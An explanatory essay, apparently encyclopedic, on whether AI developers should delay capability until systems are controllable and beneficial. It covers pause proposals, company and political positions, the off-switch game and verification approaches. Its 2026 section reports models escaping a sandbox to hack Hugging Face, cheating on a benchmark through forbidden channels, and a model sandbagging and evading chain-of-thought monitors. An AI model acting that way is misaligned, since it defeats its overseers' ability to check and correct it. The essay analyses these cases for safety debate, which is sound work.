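# Whether to delay AI until it is controllable and beneficial

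## What is the choice between capability alone and AI that is controllable and beneficial?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train artificial intelligence systems that can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and each generation can do more than the last. Some people think these companies should wait to build a more powerful system until they have good reason to believe it will stay under human control and do good. Others argue that waiting leads to deaths, since AI may help cure diseases, or that it lets less careful developers take the lead, or that developers would learn most of the same things faster by building. The dispute is about deliberate delay, which means choosing to reach a level of ability later than possible for the sake of safety or ethics.

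Almost nobody in this dispute argues for unsafe AI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and an opponent of slowing down, maintains that the United States can develop the technology safely and responsibly, according to a report in Vietnam's Tiền Phong, *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*. The choice arises when a developer could train a more capable system now but cannot yet show that people will be able to control it. In practice, choosing "capability alone" means going ahead anyway.

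### The terms, on one example

Consider an assistant on a phone that reads its owner's email, books her appointments and pays her bills.

*Capability* is what the assistant can do, whatever the purpose and whoever directs it. If it can persuade an electricity company to lower a tariff, a thief who steals the unlocked phone can use that same capability.

The assistant is *controllable* if people can direct it, correct it and stop it, now and as it grows more capable. Keeping control as it grows more capable is the harder requirement. Suppose the owner says "stop" halfway through a batch of payments and the assistant stops. She controls this version. Next month the developer releases an update that moves money between accounts faster than she can read the notices, so she no longer knows when to press the stop button, even though it still works.

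A *beneficial* system is good for the people it affects, including everyone at the other end of the emails. Control does not guarantee this, because a perfectly obedient assistant would help an owner defraud his grandmother.

*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system aims at and what its developers or users intend. If a user asks her AI assistant for an empty inbox by Friday, meaning that she wants her mail answered, and the assistant deletes all of it, alignment has failed. She has still kept control if she can restore the messages and correct the assistant.

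The opposite case, alignment without control, is stranger, but OpenAI's leaders now treat it as a serious possibility. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, argued in an essay of 30 November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. For example, an assistant might aim at exactly what its owner wants for her finances but arrange them in a way that no accountant could follow. She might well be richer, but she couldn't correct what she didn't understand, and if the alignment turned out to be slightly off, she would have no way to find out in time. Control is valuable because trust in the system's alignment could be misplaced. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also treats safety, alignment with human intent and human control as separate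 requirements, alongside a mission to benefit everyone.

A developer may sell the model behind its phone assistant to programmers, hospitals and banks as well. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers who delay such a model delay all its uses. At least at the training stage, they cannot hold back the help it would give a hacker without also holding back the help it would give a cancer laboratory.

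### What to build, when to build it, and who decides

Arguments about delay often conflate decisions that can be made separately. One is what kind of system to build. A developer can build an assistant that drafts payments and waits for the owner's approval, or one that pays by itself, and could finish either on the same day. Another is when to release it, for example by putting it on phones this month or after a year of testing. Somebody also has to be entitled to make these decisions, whether that is the developer's chief executive, a regulator, a legislature or the people who will live with the result.

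In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, focuses mainly on what kind of AI developers build. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. So he asks how to build AI as well as whether to build it. A critic could accept all of this and still question him on timing, because careful work takes time and someone has to decide how much to take.

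OpenAI's essay contains a proposal of each sort. Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which concerns the kind of system and could in principle be permanent. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, which concerns timing. In his own post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman leaves it to "society" to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but he does not say through which institution.

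Keeping the question of authority separate also clarifies some positions that otherwise look confused. Huang opposes a slowdown, yet he thinks laboratories can adjust their pace or pause when they find they have lost control of their own work, without waiting for the government to step in. He objects partly to who would order the delay. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) reports President Donald Trump's remark that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president". This remark is also about authority and doesn't address how fast AI should be developed.

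### The forms of delay

"Slowing down" can mean at least six things, and they differ a good deal in what they stop.

| Form | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Declining the work | One person's or one company's contribution | Everyone else's work |
| Withholding a release | Public access to a finished model | Training, and the developer's own use of the model |
| Pause | A defined kind of work, for a time | All work outside the definition |
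| Pacing | Nothing outright | Capability work at a reduced rate, so that safety work can keep up |
| Conditional delay | The next step, until the developer shows that stated safeguards work | Everything short of that step |
| Putting safety work first | Whatever the reassigned staff and computers would have done for capability | The rest of the capability work |

Withholding a release is the form of delay that the phone's owner would notice, because her assistant would not improve. Inside the company, work could go on much as before, with engineers using the unreleased model, perhaps to write the code for its successor. If AI systems do more and more of that work, each helping to build a more capable system that then does the same, the process is called *recursive self-improvement*, and delaying a release does nothing to slow it. Altman made a related point in September 2026, when he said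 that the industry's older safety frameworks dealt mainly with deploying finished models and too little with developing them. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI now writes "safety cases", explicit arguments that a step is safe enough, before it begins certain large runs of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for success at tasks). This is a conditional delay that takes effect earlier than a hold on release.

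Whether Anthropic's training delay counts as a pause depends almost entirely on how a pause is defined. The company has postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no security incident prompted it. Smaller research projects will continue, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports Amodei's admission that they will recover some of the lost time, though by no means all. The delay is also conditional, since Anthropic will wait longer if it finds its safeguards inadequate in January. The company is also putting safety work first and has moved dozens of technical staff out of teams such as pretraining and reinforcement learning,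 according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

The press does not always distinguish between these forms. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* opens by describing the same measure as the delayed release of a new model, which suggests that the model is already finished. It becomes clear only later in the article that training has not started.

Anthropic is also testing a much narrower pause. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into more capable successors. Safety and security researchers may still use the model during that time if the company has found it safe for internal use. The pause does not apply to Anthropic's other models or to other companies.

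Pacing is harder to identify than any of these. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that it does not mean halting model training or technical progress. Altman said much the same, adding that it does mean going more slowly than one otherwise could. But outsiders never see how fast a company would otherwise have gone. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites *The Washington Post*'s observation that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after their leaders had called for slower progress. Those releases are consistent with pacing as both men define it, but equally with no slowing at all. Amodei seems aware of the problem, since the first step of his plan is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which he calls the key to verifying any commitment on pace.

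A conditional delay may last forever or no time at all, depending on the condition and on who judges whether a developer has met it. OpenAI writes in *Our principles* that it expects periods in which it must solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work". Altman went further at the United Nations Security Council in September, arguing that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it will remain under human control.

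Declining to work on AI is the oldest and most personal way to delay it. Amodei recalls asking himself, years before he helped found Anthropic, whether to work in the field at all, and he decided to do so. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026, warning that AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. How much a resignation like his stops depends on how easily the company can find a replacement.

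### The public calls, 2015 to 2026

The early appeals sought to broaden AI research rather than delay it. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. Its signatories, who included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted researchers to work on AI's benefits to society as well as its capability. Two years later, researchers brought together by the institute at Asilomar in California drew up 23 principles, which included no timetable or stopping point. Under these principles, research should aim for beneficial rather than undirected intelligence, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and systems that improve themselves should be strictly controlled.

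In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that covered every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not agree to one quickly. Other AI research could continue. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Russell and Musk, both of whom had signed an earlier letter, signed this one too.

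No leading developer announced a pause in the six months that followed, and no government imposed one. Google was training its Gemini models by May, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Politicians took up the subject, and the British government held an international summit on AI safety that November, though it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

In September 2026, Amodei judged that a pause "made little sense back then" by asking what a developer would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models.

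This is a fair objection to a pause for alignment research. It is weaker against the signatories' proposal, which was to spend the six months developing shared safety protocols overseen by independent auditors. Setting up an auditing body doesn't require a deceptive model to study. Amodei's own 2026 proposals include mandatory audits and outside evaluators, and starting on those earlier might have been useful even if researchers could have learned little from the models of the day.

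Calls for delay spread after 2023. In October 2025 the institute gathered signatures for a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies also asked for slower progress.

### Who wants what in December 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop work on superintelligence entirely and pause advanced AI until federal rules exist. Anthropic and OpenAI want to pace development, with limits that depend on safeguards. Trump and Huang want no delay.

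Sanders and Casar presented their bill on 23 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI temporarily, until a system of federal approval replaces the pause. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* gives the bill's definition of superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains *or* has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity. A system could therefore fall under the ban without being cleverer than people in general, though the phone assistant at its present level would not. The bill's supporters include current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves.

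Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build it first, he expects great benefits, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. OpenAI's leaders similarly say that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Both companies therefore say there are conditions under which nobody should build advanced AI. They disagree with Sanders and Casar about whether those conditions hold now and whether a company can judge that. Critics such as Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), reply that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

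Trump's reasons mostly concern China. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he sees leadership in AI as a contest between the United States and China and wants minimal regulation. On 14 September he telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and dismissed the dangers of AI as a "hoax". Huang told him he was right. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage* notes that Nvidia has benefited most from spending on AI infrastructure, and its shares fell 3.4 per cent that day as investors worried about a slowdown. A week later Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

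Trump resists slower AI progress and laws that could compel it, but he does not oppose every safeguard. The White House has since set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei credits an accord between the White House and AI companies with steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that they could pass a bill. It would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

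## Can a developer know in advance that a system will be controllable and beneficial?

Companies can commit to building only controllable and beneficial AI only if they can recognise such a system before they build it. They can't be certain in advance. Even Amodei, who thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, accepts that they can never reduce them to zero. So the disagreement is about what would justify enough confidence to go ahead. Some researchers want something close to a mathematical proof. Others think engineers can only find out by building systems and correcting them, and a few think no evidence could be enough.

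### The purpose in the machine

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication), argued against the common belief that the makers of a machine can always intervene in what it does. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he pointed to draughts programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

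Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it too late. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work well but who falls because he cannot feel where his legs are. The phone's owner is in the same position once her assistant moves money faster than she can read the notices. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

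Norbert Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". While people can still step in, they can survive a badly chosen purpose by changing it, so they need to get the purpose right the first time only when they have lost control.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) extends the criticism to most of the field. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people specify an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works for Go, where the rules define winning, but much less well in ordinary life, where nobody can write down everything they care about. For example, a system that selects posts to maximise clicks can succeed by learning what its users like or by making their tastes more predictable. A more capable machine makes the problem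 worse because it pursues the flawed objective more effectively and may act early to stop anyone from interfering.

Today's language models fit this description imperfectly, because nobody writes a single goal into them. But developers do train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for scoring well, and the score can be the wrong purpose in exactly Wiener's sense.

In a book chapter, Russell argues instead for building machines that are uncertain about what people want but are still required to pursue it. Such a machine would treat people's behaviour, including any attempt to switch it off, as evidence of what they want.

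### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct. Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that is uncertain of its objective would not disable its off switch.

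Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it does not know exactly what that is. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the human what it proposes to do and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot is considering an action worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore serves its own goal better by letting her control the switch.

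Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and lets a bad one through with probability *e*, so waiting yields

6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*.

| Human's error rate | Robot waits | Robot acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

At an error rate of 0.4 the advantage of waiting has gone. At 0.5 the human might as well toss a coin.

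The break-even point is where the human would make mistakes as often as the robot. Suppose the robot gives the action a probability *p* of being good, with *p* above one half and the same stakes of 10 either way. Waiting is then better than acting only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is correctly 99 per cent sure should defer only to a human who errs less than once in a hundred times.

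This changes a great deal when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. If the robot is still 99 per cent sure of a gain of 10, but the remaining 1 per cent is a loss of 500, acting at once yields 4.9 on average, and waiting is better as long as the human errs less than about one time in three. So even a very confident robot can have reason to ask first, provided it takes the small chance of disaster into account.

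Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. Write *U* for the value of the action to the human and π(*U*) for the probability that she lets it go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(*U*)·*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

which is the average value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. If the human is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. In the example Δ is 6 − 2 = 4.

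They also study a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ²·E[π′(*U*)] − |μ|·Pr(*C*).

Here π′ measures how quickly the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions reflect what is good for her. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the switch were triggered at random.

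Deferring to a human is sometimes clearly wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool by himself should not give him an off switch, since its task is clear and he cannot judge how well it is driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the general point that a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational.

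A designer could get round this by making every robot very unsure of itself, but the robots would then perform worse. If a robot is rightly 99 per cent sure that an action is good, the stakes are 10 either way, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time, acting at once yields 9.8 on average and waiting for the human yields 9.4. A robot made artificially unsure would therefore lose 0.4 on each such decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. A company that sells such robots would feel some pressure to make them more confident.

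The model's most important omission is how to build its robot. The game assumes that the robot's goal is the human's good, which is much of what a developer would like to establish. It gives no method for training a real system to have that goal or for checking that it does. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from her choice. As the authors point out, a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide whether to go ahead. The game covers a single decision, with one human who has time to consider it and a robot that reports its plans honestly.

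A robot has less reason to accept correction as it becomes more capable, because it is wrong less often, while its proposals become harder for a person to judge, so the person makes more mistakes. The game does show, as intended, that machines can have a reason to accept correction. But the same arithmetic suggests that this reason will be weakest in the systems that worry people most, unless their designers make sure that the systems give enough weight to rare disasters.

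### Proof before building

Engineers sometimes establish in advance that a machine will behave as intended. Russell notes that chip designers routinely verify a design before production, and that engineers do the same for some security software. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and others propose a family of approaches that would do something similar for AI, using three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's surroundings work and how its actions would affect them. A *safety specification* states what must or must not happen. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

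For the phone assistant, a specification might be that it never moves more than £500 a week without its owner's approval. The world model would cover her accounts, the bank's rules and the ways the assistant can send instructions. It need not be complete, so it could leave out the weather, but it should cover every potential effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also err on the side of caution by allowing for more possibilities than will really occur.

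This looks feasible for a spending limit. It is harder for "never damages its owner's interests", because somebody would have to define her interests precisely enough for a computer to check, which is the difficulty Russell raised. The developer would have to show that the specification rules out the harms people care about, that the world model includes every route to those harms, and that the verifier can handle a system as large as a frontier model. The world model seems the most likely of these to fail. A guarantee that an assistant cannot reach the internet holds only if the world model includes every way onto the internet, and a capable system may find one that was left out.

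In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues ask whether a non-agentic system they call a Scientist AI could be safer than agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. A Scientist AI would explain and predict, much as a scientist might tell a patient what a drug is likely to do without giving it to her.

A Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, which would remove the most obvious reason for a machine to resist being turned off. But a developer would have to show that the system really has no goals, including any it picked up unintentionally in training. The developer would also need grounds to trust its answers when people cannot check them. And a Scientist AI would still need safeguards against its users. Someone who repeatedly asks it what to do next and follows its answers has in effect turned it into an agent, and a programmer could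 automate that person's role with a few lines of code.

It is also unclear whether anyone would choose a non-agentic system. Companies sell agents because customers want their emails answered and their software written, not just advice on how to do it. A proof that non-agentic systems are safe would help most if developers also had a reason to stop building agents. Both programmes also take time, which is part of their appeal to people who favour delay, but neither has a date by which it would be ready for a frontier model.

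### If full control is impossible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that full control of advanced AI is impossible. If he is right, waiting for full control is a mistake because developers will never achieve it.

Wiener gives two reasons to take the idea seriously. The first is that people's understanding lags behind what a machine does, and the lag grows as machines get faster. The second is a comparison with slavery. A slaveholder wants his slave to be intelligent, so that he is useful, and also obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener imagines a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, and thinks such slaves must often have ended up directing their masters.

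The comparison is only suggestive, because the philosopher had his own interests before anyone enslaved him, while a machine might have none, or might have aims its designers gave it. But both cases involve a gap in understanding. Even if the philosopher meant well, the Roman could not easily tell good advice from manipulation.

The argument also depends heavily on the word "full," because ruling out full control leaves open how much control a developer could achieve and whether it would be enough. Nobody has full control of a car on an icy road, or of a large company, and people accept both because they usually have enough control to avoid the worst. Occasional failures may be tolerable in a system that books appointments, but even a small failure rate may be far too high for one that could take over a power grid.

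If the argument also ruled out adequate control, a rule of "wait until you can control it" would amount to a permanent ban. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders say they would hold back in that case too, so they disagree with Yampolskiy largely about the facts.

### Learning by building

Many engineers find this too abstract and think people learn to make a technology safe by building it, watching how it fails and correcting it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view of AI safety. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* takes a similar position. The company treats safety as a science that advances through "iterative deployment", the release of systems in stages, and does not assume that theory alone can predict every problem. It wants to test systems in the real world as well as the laboratory. It also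 relies on several layers of safeguards, so that no single one has to be perfect.

This view has considerable merit. A developer who releases the phone assistant to a thousand people will probably learn within a week that it pays some bills twice. The developer could not have found every such fault just by thinking beforehand. The bank can return the money, and the developer can fix the program before a million people use it.

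The method depends on mistakes being noticeable and small enough to recover from, and on the next system being similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over. An assistant might favour certain shops for years without anyone noticing. An assistant that learns to hide its mistakes is worse, because each correction may teach it to hide them better.

Wiener saw the limit of this method in his own example of a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, because everyone would probably be dead before it had enough experience, so its designers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win on points.

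Most uses of AI are nothing like nuclear war, and for those the engineers have the better argument. A frontier model is a harder case because the same model can help people with email, write code for a bank, and might also be able to attack a power grid. A developer can learn about the first two uses from experience, but for the third it has to rely on tests that only partly resemble a real attack.

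### Control without benefit, and the reverse

Proving that a system is controllable would not prove that it is beneficial. A government could ask a perfectly controllable system to read every citizen's messages and list the people likely to join a protest. The system would pass every test of control, and its reliable obedience would make things worse for the protesters.

The developer can try to prevent this by training the system to refuse. OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model so that it can become more cautious with users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. But a system that refuses a user's requests gives that user less control, even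 though the company may still control it fully. So a claim that AI is "under human control" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans have that control.

A system with good aims can also be impossible to correct, as the arithmetic of the off-switch game shows. Suppose a hospital's AI sets the doses of its patients' medicines. It is wrong 1 time in 100, and the doctors who review its decisions are wrong 5 times in 100. If all mistakes were equally serious, a system that aimed only to help the patients would do better not to wait for the doctors. On most days, the patients would benefit. But if a supplier changed the strength of a drug without updating the label, the system would confidently keep giving the wrong dose. The nurses could see that something was wrong, but they would no longer be able to stop it.

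People who call for sound ethical design have to say whose ethics the design should follow. Russell would have the machine learn what people want, so programmers wouldn't have to write down their own moral views. But this doesn't settle what the machine should do when people want different things. If an assistant negotiates a lower rent, the outcome may be worth +10 to the tenant and −10 to her landlord. The off-switch game has only one human, with one scale of value, so it doesn't show how the assistant should weigh the tenant's gain against the landlord's loss.

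OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposes that people around the world should democratically decide the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, with individual users free to choose within those limits. The company admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. It has also stated its own preference for a future in which power is broadly distributed, which it believes is safer than one in which a few companies, governments or individuals hold it. Many people would agree but some governments would not, so a developer that builds this preference into its products is taking a side.

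The demand for delay may need less agreement than this suggests. Landlords and tenants disagree about rent, but hardly any of them want AI to kill everyone or permanently take decisions away from humans. A developer could try to rule out those outcomes before training a system and leave the rest to law, politics and the market. That would make the demand more modest and much easier to state. But it would require only good evidence that a system won't be catastrophic, and the developer could no longer claim to know beforehand that it will be beneficial.

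### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand and thought it was secure, but the models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and describes the models' actions as dangerous and not directed by any human. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.

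The agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, were mostly trying to cheat. They had 898 problems to solve, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them before. The agents discussed problems with one another through channels they were not supposed to have, and 93 per cent of the problems they discussed were among those 198. Most agents had already found the correct answers by cheating, but they carried on because they misjudged how the test would be marked. The extra effort did not improve their scores. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had reinforced some kinds of cheating. The company wanted to measure skill but had trained its models to get marks, a problem Wiener would have recognised.

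Some agents refused to join in. In their recorded reasoning they described the activity as unethical, and a few tried to stop the others. This is encouraging in a way, but it makes assurance harder, because a developer who had tested only a few copies might have seen only the ones that behaved well.

A rule delaying release until a model is safe would not have prevented the incident, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

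Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One team saw some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not recognise its significance. OpenAI also had software that monitors its models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. It also found that the instructions and software that surround its public product could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer systems in this test more than a hundredfold.

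Both sides can use these results. An engineer can point out that the tools to prevent the incident largely existed, and that OpenAI has since put more of them to use. Someone who favours delay can reply that a leading company had the tools and warnings but still did not stop it. The estimates are a little generous, because OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for. Outside confirmation is limited. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That leaves out the weeks in which the first signs appeared.

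The monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons its way to an answer. This is one of the few ways to see what a model is about to do, and it is less reliable with GPT-6 Astra than it was with earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage.

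Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it shows what Astra can do but reveals little about what it tends to do without such instructions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary text. On the company's other measures, Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own programming work, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

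So the model may be both safer and harder to check, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observes. That would make it harder to get assurance in advance. If the flags came partly from monitors that read the model's reasoning, fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour, or misbehaviour that is harder to spot. OpenAI's other alignment tests make the first explanation more likely, but they can't rule out the second, especially for a model that can underperform undetected when told to.

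Part of the change may lie in how Astra works. Fortune (2026) reports that some of its reasoning no longer takes place in natural language because of a new, more efficient design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the first press report of this had caused undue alarm, but Pachocki is still worried about the general direction. In November he proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on reliable monitoring. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports his warning that AI could speed up its own development as early as 2027, and that researchers' ability to monitor it might not keep up.

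## How much delay is worth accepting to lower the risk of catastrophe?

If nobody can be certain that a system is safe, launching it carries some risk at any date, and a developer who waits for the risk to fall has to decide when to launch. Several people have tried to calculate the best time. Their answers differ enormously, mostly because some count only people alive today while others also count everyone who might live later. The answers also depend on how many people die during the wait and how quickly safety research lowers the risk.

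### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what humanity loses by developing technology late. He took the *impersonal view*, on which good lives count equally whoever lives them, including people who may never exist. He supposed that our local supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people. On those figures, settling the supercluster one second later would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

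Bostrom concluded that reducing risk matters more than hurrying, even though every second of delay loses potential lives. An *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, would lose all of those lives, not just one second's worth. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future lasts one billion, a delay of 10 million years uses up 1 per cent of it, and cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point gains at least that much. So a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut the risk by one percentage point.

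Bostrom's figure of 10 million years is the delay that a given reduction in risk would be worth. He was not proposing that anyone wait that long, and the figure changes drastically with its assumptions.

He assumed that a good life counts the same whenever someone lives it. If lives instead count for 1 per cent less each year, the whole future, however long, is worth about as much as 100 years at today's value. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of roughly one year. Many philosophers think it is wrong to discount lives in this way, because at 1 per cent a year, one death today would count for more than 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

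Continuing background risk is harder to dismiss. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised arguments like Bostrom's partly because they neglect the dangers that would remain. Suppose humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence but still has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being destroyed by something else. It can then expect to last about 1,000 more years, so lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth about ten years of delay. For that reduction to be worth the original 10 million years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about one in a billion and stay there. It might, since a civilisation spread across many stars would be hard to destroy and superintelligence could help remove other dangers. But the 10-million-year figure then depends on a prediction about the distant future that nobody can check.

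People can also be wrong about whether a delay lowers the risk. If a pause lets a less careful developer take the lead and raises the risk by one percentage point, the same arithmetic counts just as heavily against the pause. Bostrom's 2003 argument gives utilitarians an overwhelming reason to reduce existential risk, but they need separate evidence that delay would reduce it.

### Counting only people now alive

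Bostrom noted in 2003 that speed matters more on a *person-affecting view*, on which an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, here those now alive. Someone who dies of old age in 2040 gets nothing from a safe launch in 2050. Bostrom (2026) works out what this view implies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day and everyone else will eventually die too.

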